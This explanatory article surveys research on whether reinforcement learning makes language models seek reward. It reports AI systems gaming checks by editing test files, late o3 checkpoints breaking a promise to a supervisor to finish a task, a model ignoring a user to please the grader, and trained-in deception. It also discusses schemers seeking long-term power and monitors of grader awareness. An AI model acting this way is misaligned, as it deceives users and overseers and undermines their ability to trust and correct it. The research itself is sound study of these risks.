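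On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party every time. When the documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences, the grader-pleasing copy used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader, rather than users, liked them. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader. These planted objectives may also be shallower and easier to detect than objectives that emerge from long training.

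The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints was the released model. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's style more strongly than earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against European law, the results changed much less across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

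In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
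| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly as often before it read any documents. The main effect was therefore that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

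This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model care more about what its grader rewards. But it comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

### Is reward hacking something different?

Developers often see reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by unintended means, such as editing the tests that are supposed to check its code. Højmark and colleagues report that the research organisation METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. Many people have taken reward hacking as evidence that Turner was wrong.

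Turner has since replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. A model might try to increase its reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. Or it might find an unintended solution to the task as specified, such as writing the expected answers directly into its code. He argues that developers have seen almost entirely unintended solutions, while his essay was about wanting the signal. He also notes that when Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model almost never did so.

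A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may be following a narrow habit that has nothing to do with reward. But we can check whether training on such tricks also makes a model more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. They measured how much more often each model used list comprehensions when it believed the grader preferred them, averaged over three opponents: users, OpenAI's leadership and European law.

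| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, and a habit of editing tests wouldn't lead a model to use the loop style a grader rewards. So at least in gpt-oss-120b, reward hacking occurred alongside a broader tendency to do what the grader rewards. The effect on Kimi K2.5 was much smaller, possibly because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and Kimi K2.5 comes from another developer.

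These results count against treating all reward hacking as narrow tricks, but they don't refute Turner's original claim. Turner's reward optimiser would give up the task to get the reward, whereas a model that chooses a different style of loop gives up nothing, since the code works either way. The test with the broken promise is closer to Turner's case, because in one version the model had to choose between the reward and the task. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, although it couldn't finish the task that way. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking, and we can't tell from the test whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake. In another transcript, a user asked for an odd number, a note in the prompt said that the grader rewarded even ones,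 and a late o3 checkpoint decided to ignore the user. Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked this transcript. In their wider tests of this kind, where models could see information about the grader, the two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't make it a system's main aim. He used to think an agent would form other values before it knew what reward was. But language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

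Reward hacking may also lead to bad behaviour unrelated to graders. The evidence varies with the training and the test. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini on examples of reward hacking. Both models scored 0% on the main test of misaligned behaviour. However, GPT-4o became substantially more deceptive on three other tests, and o3-mini did on two of them, but not on the one that measured invented facts. According to Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can lead to broader misalignment. Neither result shows that the models wanted reward, since a model could become generally dishonest without caring about its score.

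### What would show that a system wants reward?

Several motives can look alike while a system is in training. Redwood Research uses "motivation" to describe a system's behaviour, without claiming anything about what happens inside it. A system with a reward-seeking motivation favours whatever actions it believes will lead to high reward. This definition implies that different motives should lead to different behaviour in some situations.

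| What the system wants | The grader starts rewarding something else | It can get a high score without doing the task | It knows that nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do the task | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task |
| A high score | Follows the grader | Takes the score | Hard to predict |
| To keep its influence, so that it can pursue another aim later | Follows the grader, if scores affect its influence | Takes the score, if it helps | Pursues the other aim |
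| Nothing, because it acts from habit | Continues as before | Depends on the habit | Continues as before |

The predictions assume that the system understands its situation. The first two columns can separate a desire for reward from a desire to do the task, but they can't show whether the system wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish these two motives either. The difference matters most when nobody is grading, because a system that sought approval only to avoid modification would then have no reason to keep behaving well.

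Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make some very similar motives plausible. For example, a system might aim to be what training selects for, whether or not that means high reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* groups such systems with reward-seekers because they value selection, or something close to it, for its own sake. It calls systems "schemers" if they want to be selected because selection gives them long-term power. To tell a fitness-seeker from a reward-seeker, we would need a case where the highest-scoring behaviour is not the behaviour that training will reinforce, such as when developers discard a run in which they caught the model cheating.

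It's hard to create the situation in the last column, because a capable model may suspect it is being watched. Looking inside the model, the approach Mikulik preferred, could help. Højmark and colleagues summarise some early results from Anthropic's reports. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers identified an internal representation of the grader. When they pushed the network's activity away from it, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

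That experiment shows that the representation helped the model earn reward, but not that reward was the model's goal. A student who wants to pass an exam only so that she can become a doctor also thinks about the examiner, and would probably do worse if she couldn't.
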